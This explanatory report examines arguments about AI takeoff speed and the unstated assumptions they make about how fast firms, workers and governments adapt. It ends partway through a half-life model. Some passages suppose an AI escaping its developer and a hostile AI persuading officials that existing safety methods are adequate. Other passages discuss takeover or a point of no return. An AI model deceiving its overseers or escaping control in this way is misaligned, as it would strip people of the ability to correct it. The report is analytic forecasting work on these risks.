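# How fast societies adapt: the unstated premise in arguments about AI takeoff speed

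## What takeoff speed measures

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having limited influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The term comes from a debate about advanced AI that philosophers and computer scientists began and that economists, AI companies and governments have since joined. One of the main disagreements is how long takeoff would last, and estimates range from minutes to centuries.

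People care how long a takeoff would last because they draw practical conclusions from it, such as how much warning governments would get or how many workers would lose their jobs at once. But a change is only fast or slow relative to something else. Two years is a long time for a software company but not for a legislature. These conclusions therefore also depend on how fast workers, firms and governments adapt, which most authors leave unstated. Takeoff speed itself is hard to pin down, because people who write about it have been timing different things.

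### Calendar time, output and tasks

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long it takes to get from a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence to one far beyond any human. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) restates his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). The scheme is easy to grasp, but nearly all the durations that forecasters now argue about, from six months to nine years, fall into the moderate category. It also measures only the machine's progress, so a laboratory could in principle complete the whole takeoff before anyone outside had used the result.

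In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) The takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it. This test can be applied using output statistics, without agreeing on what human-level intelligence means.

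Even a "slow" takeoff, as the test defines it, would be fast by historical standards. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year. World output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, and US output by a little over 2 percent, which doubles it in more than 30. World output grew fastest on record from 1950 to 1973, when growth of nearly 5 percent a year doubled it in about fifteen years. At the height of its boom, China doubled its output in about seven years. In a slow takeoff, the entire world would grow almost twice as fast as China did then, and growth would speed up further until output doubled in a single year.

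AI Impacts looked for historical precedents for a fast takeoff by applying the test to longer doubling times. It asked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled within four times that many years. It found two cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, for which records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify. A fast takeoff would therefore have almost no precedent in the order of its doublings, and even a slow takeoff would involve faster doublings than any before it.

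A takeoff can also count as slow on this test and still give little warning. Suppose that people produce 100 units of output a year, that AI can produce the same things without them, and that AI output triples annually. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1 and the total was about 101. Total output therefore almost doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in what people produce would complete the doubling. Yet halfway through the four years, AI produced only a tenth of total output. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would count as fast. Where AI and people produce more together than apart, as they do today, gains show up in output earlier, which makes a takeoff more likely to count as slow.

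The terms "slow" and "fast" can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* points out that if two paths end at the same place, the gradual one is higher at every earlier moment. The world therefore changes sooner in a "slow" takeoff, with capable AI already at work in the years when the "fast" world still looks normal.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, avoided both words in a 2023 model by estimating the length of takeoff in years. The period starts when AI could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends when AI could readily do all of them as well as a human professional. Because this definition depends on what AI could do, the period can start before any office has bought a system that capable.

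### Estimates of the length

Davidson's calculation has two parts, a distance and a speed. The distance is measured in effective compute, meaning the computation used to train a model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. Developers would cover that distance in nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or in two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Davidson expected growth in or near that range, partly because AI would by then be doing some of the research. In the model's simulations, AI's help with research shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

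The distance is the less certain of the two quantities. One argument for a short distance is that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees could do very little of our work, so a modest increase in scale may be enough to go from some competence to full competence. But machines have uneven strengths. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and machines have since taken over perhaps 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of that time, using methods that are far from able to do the rest. AI might likewise do a fifth of today's tasks long before it can do the last fifth.

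The table below gives Davidson's 2023 probabilities, which assume that fully capable AI arrives by 2100. The last column also assumes that such AI needs about a hundred-thousandth of the training computation in Davidson's central case.

| Chance that takeoff lasts less than | 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | All cognitive tasks, much lower training requirement |
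|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Davidson described these numbers as still in flux. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. With newer data, Davidson's model puts the arrival of fully capable AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, rather than in 2040 as it originally did. The earlier arrival date does not by itself show how long the takeoff would last.

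The most detailed current work on the length of takeoff comes from the same AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. A widely circulated figure of about 18 months at full speed comes from the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. The interval begins at the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it. It ends at Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks but is not yet superintelligence. The group says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed, then introduces the 1.5 years "for the sake of example" in a worked illustration of how a regulator might set a limit on risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an international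 pause, uses the 18 months as its baseline and also labels it a scenario input.

The group does publish real forecasts for the same stretch. Gan reports that, as of late October 2026, the shortest median was 9 months and the longest 18, while the 90th percentiles lay between 3.6 and 15.5 years. So 18 months is at the slow end of the central guesses, and even these forecasters give a one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts longer than several years, or longer than fifteen on the most cautious forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave a median of 1.25 years for this stretch. Lifland's median for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, with an 80th percentile of about ten. Lifland's median dates for the two earlier milestones were about 2032 and 2035, but the three-year gap between them is not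 the median length of the takeoff. The wait for the Automated Coder and the takeoff after it both have a long tail of slow outcomes, so the median of their total exceeds the sum of their medians, and subtracting one published date from the other will tend to overstate the length of the takeoff.

The long tail reflects uncertainty about how much AI research can speed itself up. Once AI writes all the code, research is limited by computing power for experiments and by what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If better taste produces still better taste quickly enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. AI Futures Project reports that this happened in 38 percent of simulations with Lifland's inputs in the December 2025 version of the model. In the median case, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the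 last when only taste was improving, and further progress then depended on more chips.

Nobody has observed a takeoff, and only some of the model's inputs rest on data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates. The group describes the model's step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else as very rough, and the endpoint of the 18-month interval depends on that step. The group clarified in August 2026 that its forecasts describe what happens if developers go as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows them down. It would prefer a slower pace, and its own plan, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, would spread development over roughly a decade.

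Davidson's three years and the newer 18 months measure different intervals, so they don't show that the expected takeoff has halved. The newer interval starts when AI has mastered one occupation and ends when it reaches the level of top experts. Davidson's starts when AI can do a fifth of all tasks and ends at the level of an ordinary professional. The length of a takeoff also doesn't show how fast capability grows at each stage. In Gan's version of the 18-month takeoff, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and only three more to cover the rest. The halfway mark depends on how one scales capability, and the acceleration is an assumption of the model, but a society on such a path would have much less than 18 months to deal with the most capable systems.

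### Capability, adoption, output and adjustment

All these estimates concern what AI can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, attributes part of the disagreement among forecasters to their predicting different things: technical capability, operational deployment, or the transformation of society. Christiano's test is based on economic output, so output has to be considered separately too, making four quantities, each with its own speed.

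Capability is the set of tasks AI could do if somebody put it to work on them. Adoption is the process in which firms and people start using AI and reorganize their work around it. If developers manage to keep AI doing what people want, Davidson guessed, AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent in about three years, but would take about ten years to go from being used in 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent. Davidson expected adoption to be slower because new technologies take time to install, workers and organizations that stand to lose will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. Davidson held this view weakly. Companies might keep their best systems for their own research and then release vastly better ones all at once, in which case adoption would start late and go very fast.

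A survey of AI researchers produced a far larger gap, but it is poor evidence about how long adoption takes because much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues read the second question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Futures Project describes it as asking when all occupations become "fully automatable", which is a question about feasibility.

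Output, the total of goods and services that an economy produces, can lag behind adoption of what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that improves through use, such as electricity or computing. Much of the value of such a technology depends on other changes, like new equipment, new skills and new ways of dividing up work, and firms pay for these before they see the benefit. Davidson estimated about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. Even in *AI 2027*, a very fast scenario, the intelligence explosion comes in 2027 and the industrial explosion in 2028 and 2029 because, as Lifland explains to AXRP, robots and factories take time to build.

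The fourth quantity is how far society has adjusted, which includes both adjustment in a narrow sense and response. Adjustment in the narrow sense is the recovery of workers, firms and regions from the losses that a change has caused. Response is the changes that governments and other public institutions make to their rules, protections or defences. Adaptation means adoption, adjustment and response together. Economists can express the speed of adjustment as a half-life, the time it takes to close half of the remaining gap, but no estimate of takeoff length includes one.

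In a hypothetical case, AI goes in eighteen months from sorting simple insurance claims to settling every kind of claim as well as the best human examiner. Insurers then need five years to rebuild their software, rewrite their contracts and satisfy their regulators. Claims cost less to settle, but the saving has little effect on national output. In the fourth year, a fifty-year-old examiner loses a job with the largest employer in a small town, and at sixty still earns less than in that job. The examiner is covered by unemployment rules that the legislature wrote for temporary layoffs.

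## Where the arguments assume a rate of adaptation

Most practical conclusions about takeoff come from one of four arguments: that a slower takeoff would be safer, that slow adoption will keep AI's effects gradual, that weaker AI will give the world warning of stronger AI, or that AI capabilities will advance faster than society can adapt. Each depends on a different premise about how fast firms, workers or public institutions adapt. That premise is in italics in the lists below.

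### A slower takeoff is safer

The simplest form of the argument is that a slow takeoff leaves time to fix mistakes. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Developers can now block a newly discovered jailbreak in the next version of the model, and they could keep doing so in a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, they might have to prevent every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready.

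1. AI shows its dangers in mild forms before it shows them in catastrophic ones.
2. A slower takeoff leaves more time between the mild forms and the catastrophic ones.
3. *Developers, workers and governments can do most of what they need to do in the extra time.*
4. Therefore, a slower takeoff is safer.

Suppose a takeoff lasts five years instead of two. The extra years matter only for safeguards that take between two and five years to put in place. They make no difference to a safeguard that developers can build in six months, which would be ready anyway, or to a law that takes ten years to pass and enforce, which would still be late. The benefit of a slower takeoff therefore depends on how many important safeguards take between two and five years.

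The jailbreak is a favourable example because the company responsible can fix the fault without anyone else's agreement. Governments usually have to agree on what the problem is before they can act, and a worker who has lost a job can't fix the local labour market. The premise in italics could therefore be true only of developers. In that case, a slower takeoff would prevent some technical failures but do little for the people whose jobs disappeared.

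For workers, the argument also assumes that a given number of job losses does more damage when the losses come quickly. If losing a job did a worker the same harm at any speed, a slower takeoff would only spread the damage over more years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are among the few who state this premise. They find it plausible that faster transitions do more harm, and note that some economists say this of the China shock, the rapid growth in Chinese imports that cost many American factory workers their jobs. They add that regulators, legal systems and democratic procedures might lag behind, that there would be less time to put safeguards in place, and that political elites might use a brief surge in power to capture institutions. They hedge most of these claims and give no rate of adaptation for any of them.

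Cunningham and colleagues describe what would happen if AI progress began to accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power. They roughly estimate that this acceleration has not started, because it would require each extra point on a standard index of AI capability to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. The recent figure is about 9 percent, though it is probably rising.

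Some people use the same argument to make a bolder recommendation. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that tries to make the best case for a view close to OpenAI's, concludes that the safest course might be for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come soon, as long as progress towards it is slow and free of jumps. Starting early brings the danger closer, so this plan helps only if people get more done during a long takeoff than they would have done by waiting. They might get less done if years of living with AI without a disaster lead them to dismiss warnings as alarmist. AI is also harder to switch off once the economy runs on it.

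The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject the conclusion altogether. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on their book's website, states that takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome. They think AI that keeps improving at any speed will end in human extinction, and that the chance of a fast takeoff is only a reason to act soon. On this view, extra years are useful only if people use them to stop the technology.

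### Slow adoption keeps AI's effects gradual

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people worry too much about the speed of AI progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They don't claim that its effects will be small, but they think people should expect those effects to arrive the way the effects of earlier technologies did, and should treat AI accordingly.

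Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as a large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters try it out, for instance to make simple apps for themselves. People and organizations change how they do things only in the last stage. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the limits are lowest in the last stages. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

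1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it.
2. People and organizations take AI into use gradually, because they have to learn, reorganize and satisfy regulators. Better AI does not remove these limits.
3. *Harm and power come mainly through broad deployment, at the pace of cautious users.*
4. Therefore, AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities race ahead.

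The first premise is nearly a truism, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge about their thesis as a whole. But "deploy" can describe a hospital letting AI choose treatments, an AI company running an unreleased model on its own servers to do research, or a criminal using a model to break into a bank. The hospital has good reasons to go slowly. Many doctors use AI to transcribe their notes, but malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage them from handing over decisions about patients. The criminal has no such reasons, and the company may have fewer. The conclusion therefore follows for harms that require many careful people to cooperate, but extending it to harm in general requires the premise in italics.

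Narayanan and Kapoor's case about safety rests only partly on slow adoption. They argue separately that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. They also say that a reader can consistently accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety. An example of a catastrophe that needed no broad deployment would therefore undermine the argument from slow adoption, but it would not settle whether people can control AI without solving alignment.

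Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. They say that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems themselves. If companies and governments removed those limits and gave AI broad authority, the prediction would fail because people had ignored the prescription. Although Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, they want policymakers who can react quickly when something unexpected happens, since nobody can predict AI's social effects well.

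They say recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would make them more likely to be wrong. They don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because improving its own design doesn't let an AI remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems.

### Weaker AI will give warning

Paul Christiano, whose test of takeoff speed uses world output, expects firms to move much faster. In the 2018 essay that introduced the test, Christiano argued that very powerful AI, which might raise economic growth to 50 percent a year, would come years before incredibly powerful AI, which could raise it to 100 percent. By then everyone would see that AI was transforming the world. Developers could try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand the problem. Christiano did not find this especially comforting, because the process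 would take only a few years and people who had not prepared could easily fail.

1. Before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is slightly worse.
2. Slightly worse AI would be almost as useful, so people could transform the economy with it.
3. *Firms absorb the weaker AI in the few years before its successor arrives.*
4. Therefore, AI will visibly transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI exists, and the world will be forewarned.

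How much warning the economy gives depends partly on the premise in italics. If the weaker AI comes *g* years before the stronger one, and firms take *a* years to absorb it, there are *g* − *a* years of warning. If the gap is three years and firms need one, there are two years of warning. If firms need five, the weaker AI transforms the economy two years after the stronger AI arrives.

Christiano briefly addressed this point. He argued that today's AI takes a long time to deploy and very powerful AI will take little, so the AI in between should take an intermediate length of time. The main objection is in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of Yudkowsky's comments on the essay and the conversation that followed. Yudkowsky thought that most of the delay had nothing to do with technology. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it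 took years. AI that translated perfectly would not open borders to trade and workers, because language is not what keeps them closed. If governments cared that much about doubling output, they could already allow more immigration and housing. In his view, an invention brings economic gains only if it is good enough to get around the bureaucracy. He gave the example of Bitcoin, which escaped the regulators when a digital currency only 10 percent better than its predecessors would have been illegal.

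Christiano answered that AI could help produce far more solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines, among other things. Some places might refuse to build them, but he thought it improbable that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, so governments can all make the same mistake without coordinating. Christiano's scenario also did not depend on adoption by the typical firm, which would be a much harder condition to meet. Google was then about 1 percent of the US economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to between 10 and 20 percent. A few technology companies and their suppliers could then produce much of the visible change while most offices carried on as before.

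They disagreed in the same way about cars. Yudkowsky imagined a company whose technology was good enough both to end the world and to drive a car properly, and he imagined the world ending a few years before regulators approved the car. Christiano expected self-driving cars to be on the roads before technology became that powerful, so the company would only have to improve them. They disagreed about how much of the AI that matters would reach people as an update to something they already use, though both could be right about how long a regulator takes to approve a new kind of product.

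Near the end of the conversation, Christiano said the main thing he had learned was that Yudkowsky thought someone might unexpectedly build a model that could end the world, but not one that could earn a lot of money, because of regulation, local opposition to building and general sluggishness. Yudkowsky accepted this and added a technical reason. The dangerous system might be the first to cross some threshold, as a nuclear pile does when its chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, and systems just below the threshold would be far less useful. Christiano called that the real disagreement and did not believe in any such threshold. How fast firms adapt determines how much warning the economy gives, unless such a threshold exists, in which case the second premise fails and their speed hardly matters.

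Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" already by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged. Yudkowsky answered that the world had freaked out about Covid too, but the US drug regulator had kept to its leisurely pace, and rich countries had not rushed to build more factories once they had their own vaccines. Even if firms absorbed AI as fast as Christiano expects, the warning this gave would protect people only if governments acted on it.

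### Capability will outrun society

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that we should watch for the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome of AI development, instead of watching economic output. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but each would follow after its own delay, and the two may require different capabilities. Anyone who uses growth to measure danger therefore has to show that the two would arrive at about the same time, and Kokotajlo saw no reason to expect that.

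1. AI could become capable of seizing control of the future, or of helping a small group to seize it, within a few years.
2. Whoever used AI in this way would not have to wait for most firms and people to adopt it.
3. *Public institutions respond slowly, even in an emergency.*
4. Therefore, the world may pass the point of no return before society has adapted.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons for the second premise. To replace millions of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction could benefit from a single brilliant adviser that cost a million dollars a day to run. Speeding up the world economy takes time because people have to design products, test them and build factories, whereas political and military takeovers can be quick. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A hostile AI might not need to take over at first if it could persuade officials that the existing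 safety methods worked and that the people calling for more were paranoid. Many respected people would already be saying so, and the AI would only have to support them.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European empire. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still growing roughly as it had since antiquity and did not accelerate much until around 1850. This shows that a transfer of power can come before an acceleration in growth. It is weaker evidence about how fast such a transfer can happen, since the conquests took generations and most of the defeated societies shared no public institutions that could have responded. Kokotajlo warned against relying on the analogy and allowed that the point of no return might also come years after growth had accelerated.

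He also described how output could be a misleading measure in both directions. In one scenario, companies take years to put AI to use, so growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period at 30 percent. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though everyone has seen the danger coming and has had plenty of smaller accidents to learn from. In the other, a government and a technology company pool their computers and abruptly produce a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It soon neutralizes its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so by the same test the takeoff is slow.

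Yudkowsky expected an even sharper contrast, with ordinary economic growth until the moment everybody dies. This was partly because the same slow regulators who undermine Christiano's forewarning would hold back the profitable uses of AI, while a superintelligent AI would act without their approval.

Scott Alexander gives the most explicit numbers in *My AI Opinions* (2026). Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, then estimates how long several later developments would take. His diffusion gap is the time from AGI until AI is actually doing half of those jobs. His superhuman gap is the time from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields.

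| Time from AGI to | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields (superhuman gap) | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs (diffusion gap) | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

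Alexander based his estimate of ten years for diffusion on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread from jobs where it was invaluable to most jobs. He shortened the time because AI seems to be spreading faster. Regulation accounts for much of the chance that the gap lasts more than three years and almost all of the chance that it lasts more than ten. The gap could be shorter mainly because AI could manage its own adoption. A company that buys computers needs technicians, security experts and special software, but a capable enough AI could do all that work itself and even plan staff training.

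Alexander concludes that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading, because the median superhuman gap is shorter than the median diffusion gap. The two medians don't strictly establish this, since the gaps are connected by the effect superhuman AI would have in speeding up adoption. But that effect could begin only once superhuman AI existed, so it wouldn't change the order.

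The last row of the table fits the argument less well. Alexander gives the point of no return the same median as the diffusion gap because he thinks AI would probably need either wide adoption, or far greater intelligence and some unknown amount of adoption, before people could no longer stop it. He calls the number hand-wavy. In the single scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and the point of no return comes around then or in the early 2040s. Capability outruns adoption in that scenario, but adoption is well advanced by the time people lose control and may contribute to that loss.

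Alexander sees a 50 percent chance of a warning shot before the point of no return. He means an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 2001 attacks or the first weeks of Covid. He expects governments to ban open-source AI after the first warning shot, if high costs have not already ended it. That would be a quick response, at least on one point, so the argument works only if no warning comes, or if the response is too slow or misses the real danger. Yudkowsky's remarks about Covid are an argument for the second possibility, but how fast governments have moved in emergencies has to be checked against evidence.

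### Opposite conclusions from the same belief

Narayanan, Kapoor and Yudkowsky all believe that institutions are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's effects will be gradual, while Yudkowsky concludes that disaster will strike a world that still looks normal. Both arguments can be valid because they concern different things that institutions do slowly.

Suppose a country's government takes five years over everything. If a company asks permission to sell a drug that AI has designed, nobody takes the drug for five years. If officials begin to write rules for what AI companies may do with unreleased models inside their own laboratories, the companies work without those rules for five years. This report calls the first delay slow adoption, because it holds back an effect of AI. It calls the second slow response, because it delays a protection and leaves people exposed to whatever AI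 does without being adopted.

Both conclusions could come true. Jobs and prices might change gradually for ten years, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while in the third year a system that no customer had ever used escaped from the company that built it. So the slowness of hospitals and insurers, which both sides accept, can't settle the dispute. They disagree about whether serious harm can happen without involving such users, and whether sufficiently capable AI could overcome the obstacles that slow them down.

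The forewarning Christiano expects is harder to reconcile with the other views, because it requires at least some firms to absorb AI quickly. Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor all disagree with him on that point. The argument for a slower takeoff similarly conflicts with the claim that AI capabilities will advance faster than society can adapt. If governments can't respond even in an emergency, a few more years of takeoff won't help them much.

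### What the opposing camps agree on

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) explicitly separates the "capabilities takeoff" of AI itself from the "impact takeoff" of its effects. Davidson and Alexander both estimate how many years adoption will take, but neither estimates how quickly displaced workers recover or governments act.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the people behind the rival *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The first of their eleven points of agreement was that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they agreed, AI will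 spread fairly gradually, as industries come to trust it and build the systems they need to use it, and people whose tasks it takes over will probably be able to move to others. The *AI 2027* group added in a note that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

The second point was that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Such an AI would by definition be better than people at moving on to new tasks, so workers could no longer stay ahead of it by changing what they do. This is a limited concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, because they don't expect strong AGI that soon. At the time, they thought people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, whereas the other three gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035.

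Those dates reflect a disagreement about whether capability can get far ahead of adoption. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't produce strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from use in the real world and the pace of that use would limit its progress. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate dramatically inside AI companies once AI has fully automated AI research. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption slows AI itself, and the first premise of the argument that capability will outrun society is false.

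Money could also link adoption to capability. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if progress continues to require more computing power, even small obstacles to selling AI would reduce the revenue that pays for that power. For now, investors supply most of the money that AI companies spend, so the companies can spend more than their customers pay them for as long as investors expect sales to catch up. Public opposition can also limit capability directly. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

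In Asterisk, the camps also agreed that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. In effect, this asks powerful users to be as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be. The camps agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it against cyberattacks and other threats. They also agreed that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for one. A company that kept such an improvement secret would have no customers to slow it down, and governments could not respond to something they did not know about.

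## How to define and measure a rate of adaptation

A rate of adaptation is the speed at which something changes from an old state to a new one, so a definition must specify what is changing and what state it must reach. "Society needs ten years" could refer to the time firms need to put AI to use, laid-off workers need to recover their incomes, or legislatures need to act. People can easily mistake data on one of these for evidence about another.

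### Adoption, adjustment and response

Suppose a trucking company buys payroll software in January. By December it runs its whole payroll on the software and has dismissed its payroll clerk, who earned $50,000. Two years later the clerk finds work in a warehouse office for $38,000. The clerk's pay then rises at the same rate as everyone else's, so it never catches up with that of similar workers who kept their jobs. In the seventh year the state legislature creates a wage subsidy for displaced office workers, but only those who lose their jobs after the law takes effect.

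| | What to measure | When it is complete | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The share of suitable work for which firms use the technology and have reorganized | Firms use it everywhere they ever will | After one year |
| Adjustment | The gap between what the affected people earn and what they would have earned without the change | The gap is zero | Never |
| Response | The time until a new rule, protection or defence takes effect | It is in force | After seven years, too late for this clerk |

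The target for adjustment is the hardest to determine, because nobody can observe what the clerk would have earned otherwise. The old wage is the wrong target because someone who gets back to it after ten years is still behind if similar workers' pay has risen by a fifth. Economists therefore compare displaced workers with similar workers whose jobs survived. This comparison can mislead if the new technology also holds down the pay of those who kept their jobs, because the gap then narrows without anyone gaining.

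The clerk's experience is common. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements to track which occupations had come to require more computer and software skills. Workers who lost their jobs often lacked the skills that new jobs in their old occupation required, so they moved to lower-paying occupations where their existing skills were still useful. In a summary of the study, they add that people leaving the most exposed occupations account for the result. Many of these people found work, so they would be counted as recovered if recovery were measured by the employment rate.

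Response differs from the other two because a law is either in force or not, so a delay in years describes it better than a half-life does. Response can also help people who never adjust. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that compensation could exceed a displaced worker's former pay, leaving that worker financially better off even without a new job.

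Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" in a narrower sense, for measures that reduce the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, or plant false documents to mislead a thief who gets in. This definition excludes adoption and rules about which models a company may release, though such rules count as a response under the table's definition. Bernardi and colleagues call society's capacity to adapt its "resilience". A country could be highly resilient and still respond late if nobody decided to use that capacity.

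### A gap that closes at a constant rate

The simplest model assumes that a fixed share of the remaining gap closes each year. Let x be the state that society has reached and x* the fully adapted state, or target. Then

dx/dt = λ(x* − x)

where λ is the rate of adaptation. If the target stays still, the gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), and half of it has closed after

H = ln 2/λ

years. This is the half-life. A half-life of ten years means that λ is about 0.07, so roughly 7 percent of the remaining gap closes each year. Half the gap is left after ten years, a quarter after twenty and an eighth after thirty.

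To estimate a half-life, a researcher needs to measure the gap at least twice. If the gap is G₀ at first and G₁ after t years, then H = t × ln 2/ln(G₀/G₁). A wage gap that narrows from 20 to 15 percent in eight years has a half-life of about 19 years. The researcher needs a third measurement to check whether the rate was constant, as the model assumes.

Unemployment falls roughly exponentially during recoveries. Hall and Kudlyak (2022), in *The Inexorable Recoveries of Unemployment*, studied the ten US recoveries between 1948 and 2019 and found that unemployment fell by about a tenth of its level in a typical year of recovery, for instance from 7 percent to 6.3. The half-life depends on what level counts as adjusted. It is about seven years if that level is zero, which nobody expects unemployment to reach. If the level is 3.5 percent, half of the gap from 7 percent closes in about three years.

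An economy can also adapt at a different rate from the people in it. Hall and Kudlyak note that unemployment falls much more slowly than one would expect from individual workers' chances of finding a job.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2022) also uses a constant rate, in an economic model of workers whose jobs have been disrupted by machines or imports. The rate is the chance that such a worker moves to an undisrupted job in a given year. It is 2.7 percent for Americans in routine jobs that automation threatened and 1.8 percent for those in industries exposed to Chinese imports. These rates imply half-lives of about 26 and 39 years. Lehr and Restrepo chose the rates that made their model reproduce income losses other economists had measured, rather than observing the moves directly, so the half-lives depend on the model's accuracy.

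### When the target keeps moving

AI keeps improving, so the target may move before society reaches it. Suppose the target doubles every D years, which means that it grows at the rate g = ln 2/D. Society then settles at a constant fraction f of the target. To stay at that fraction, x has to grow at the same rate as x*, so dx/dt = g × f × x*. The model also requires that dx/dt = λ(1 − f)x*. Setting the two equal gives

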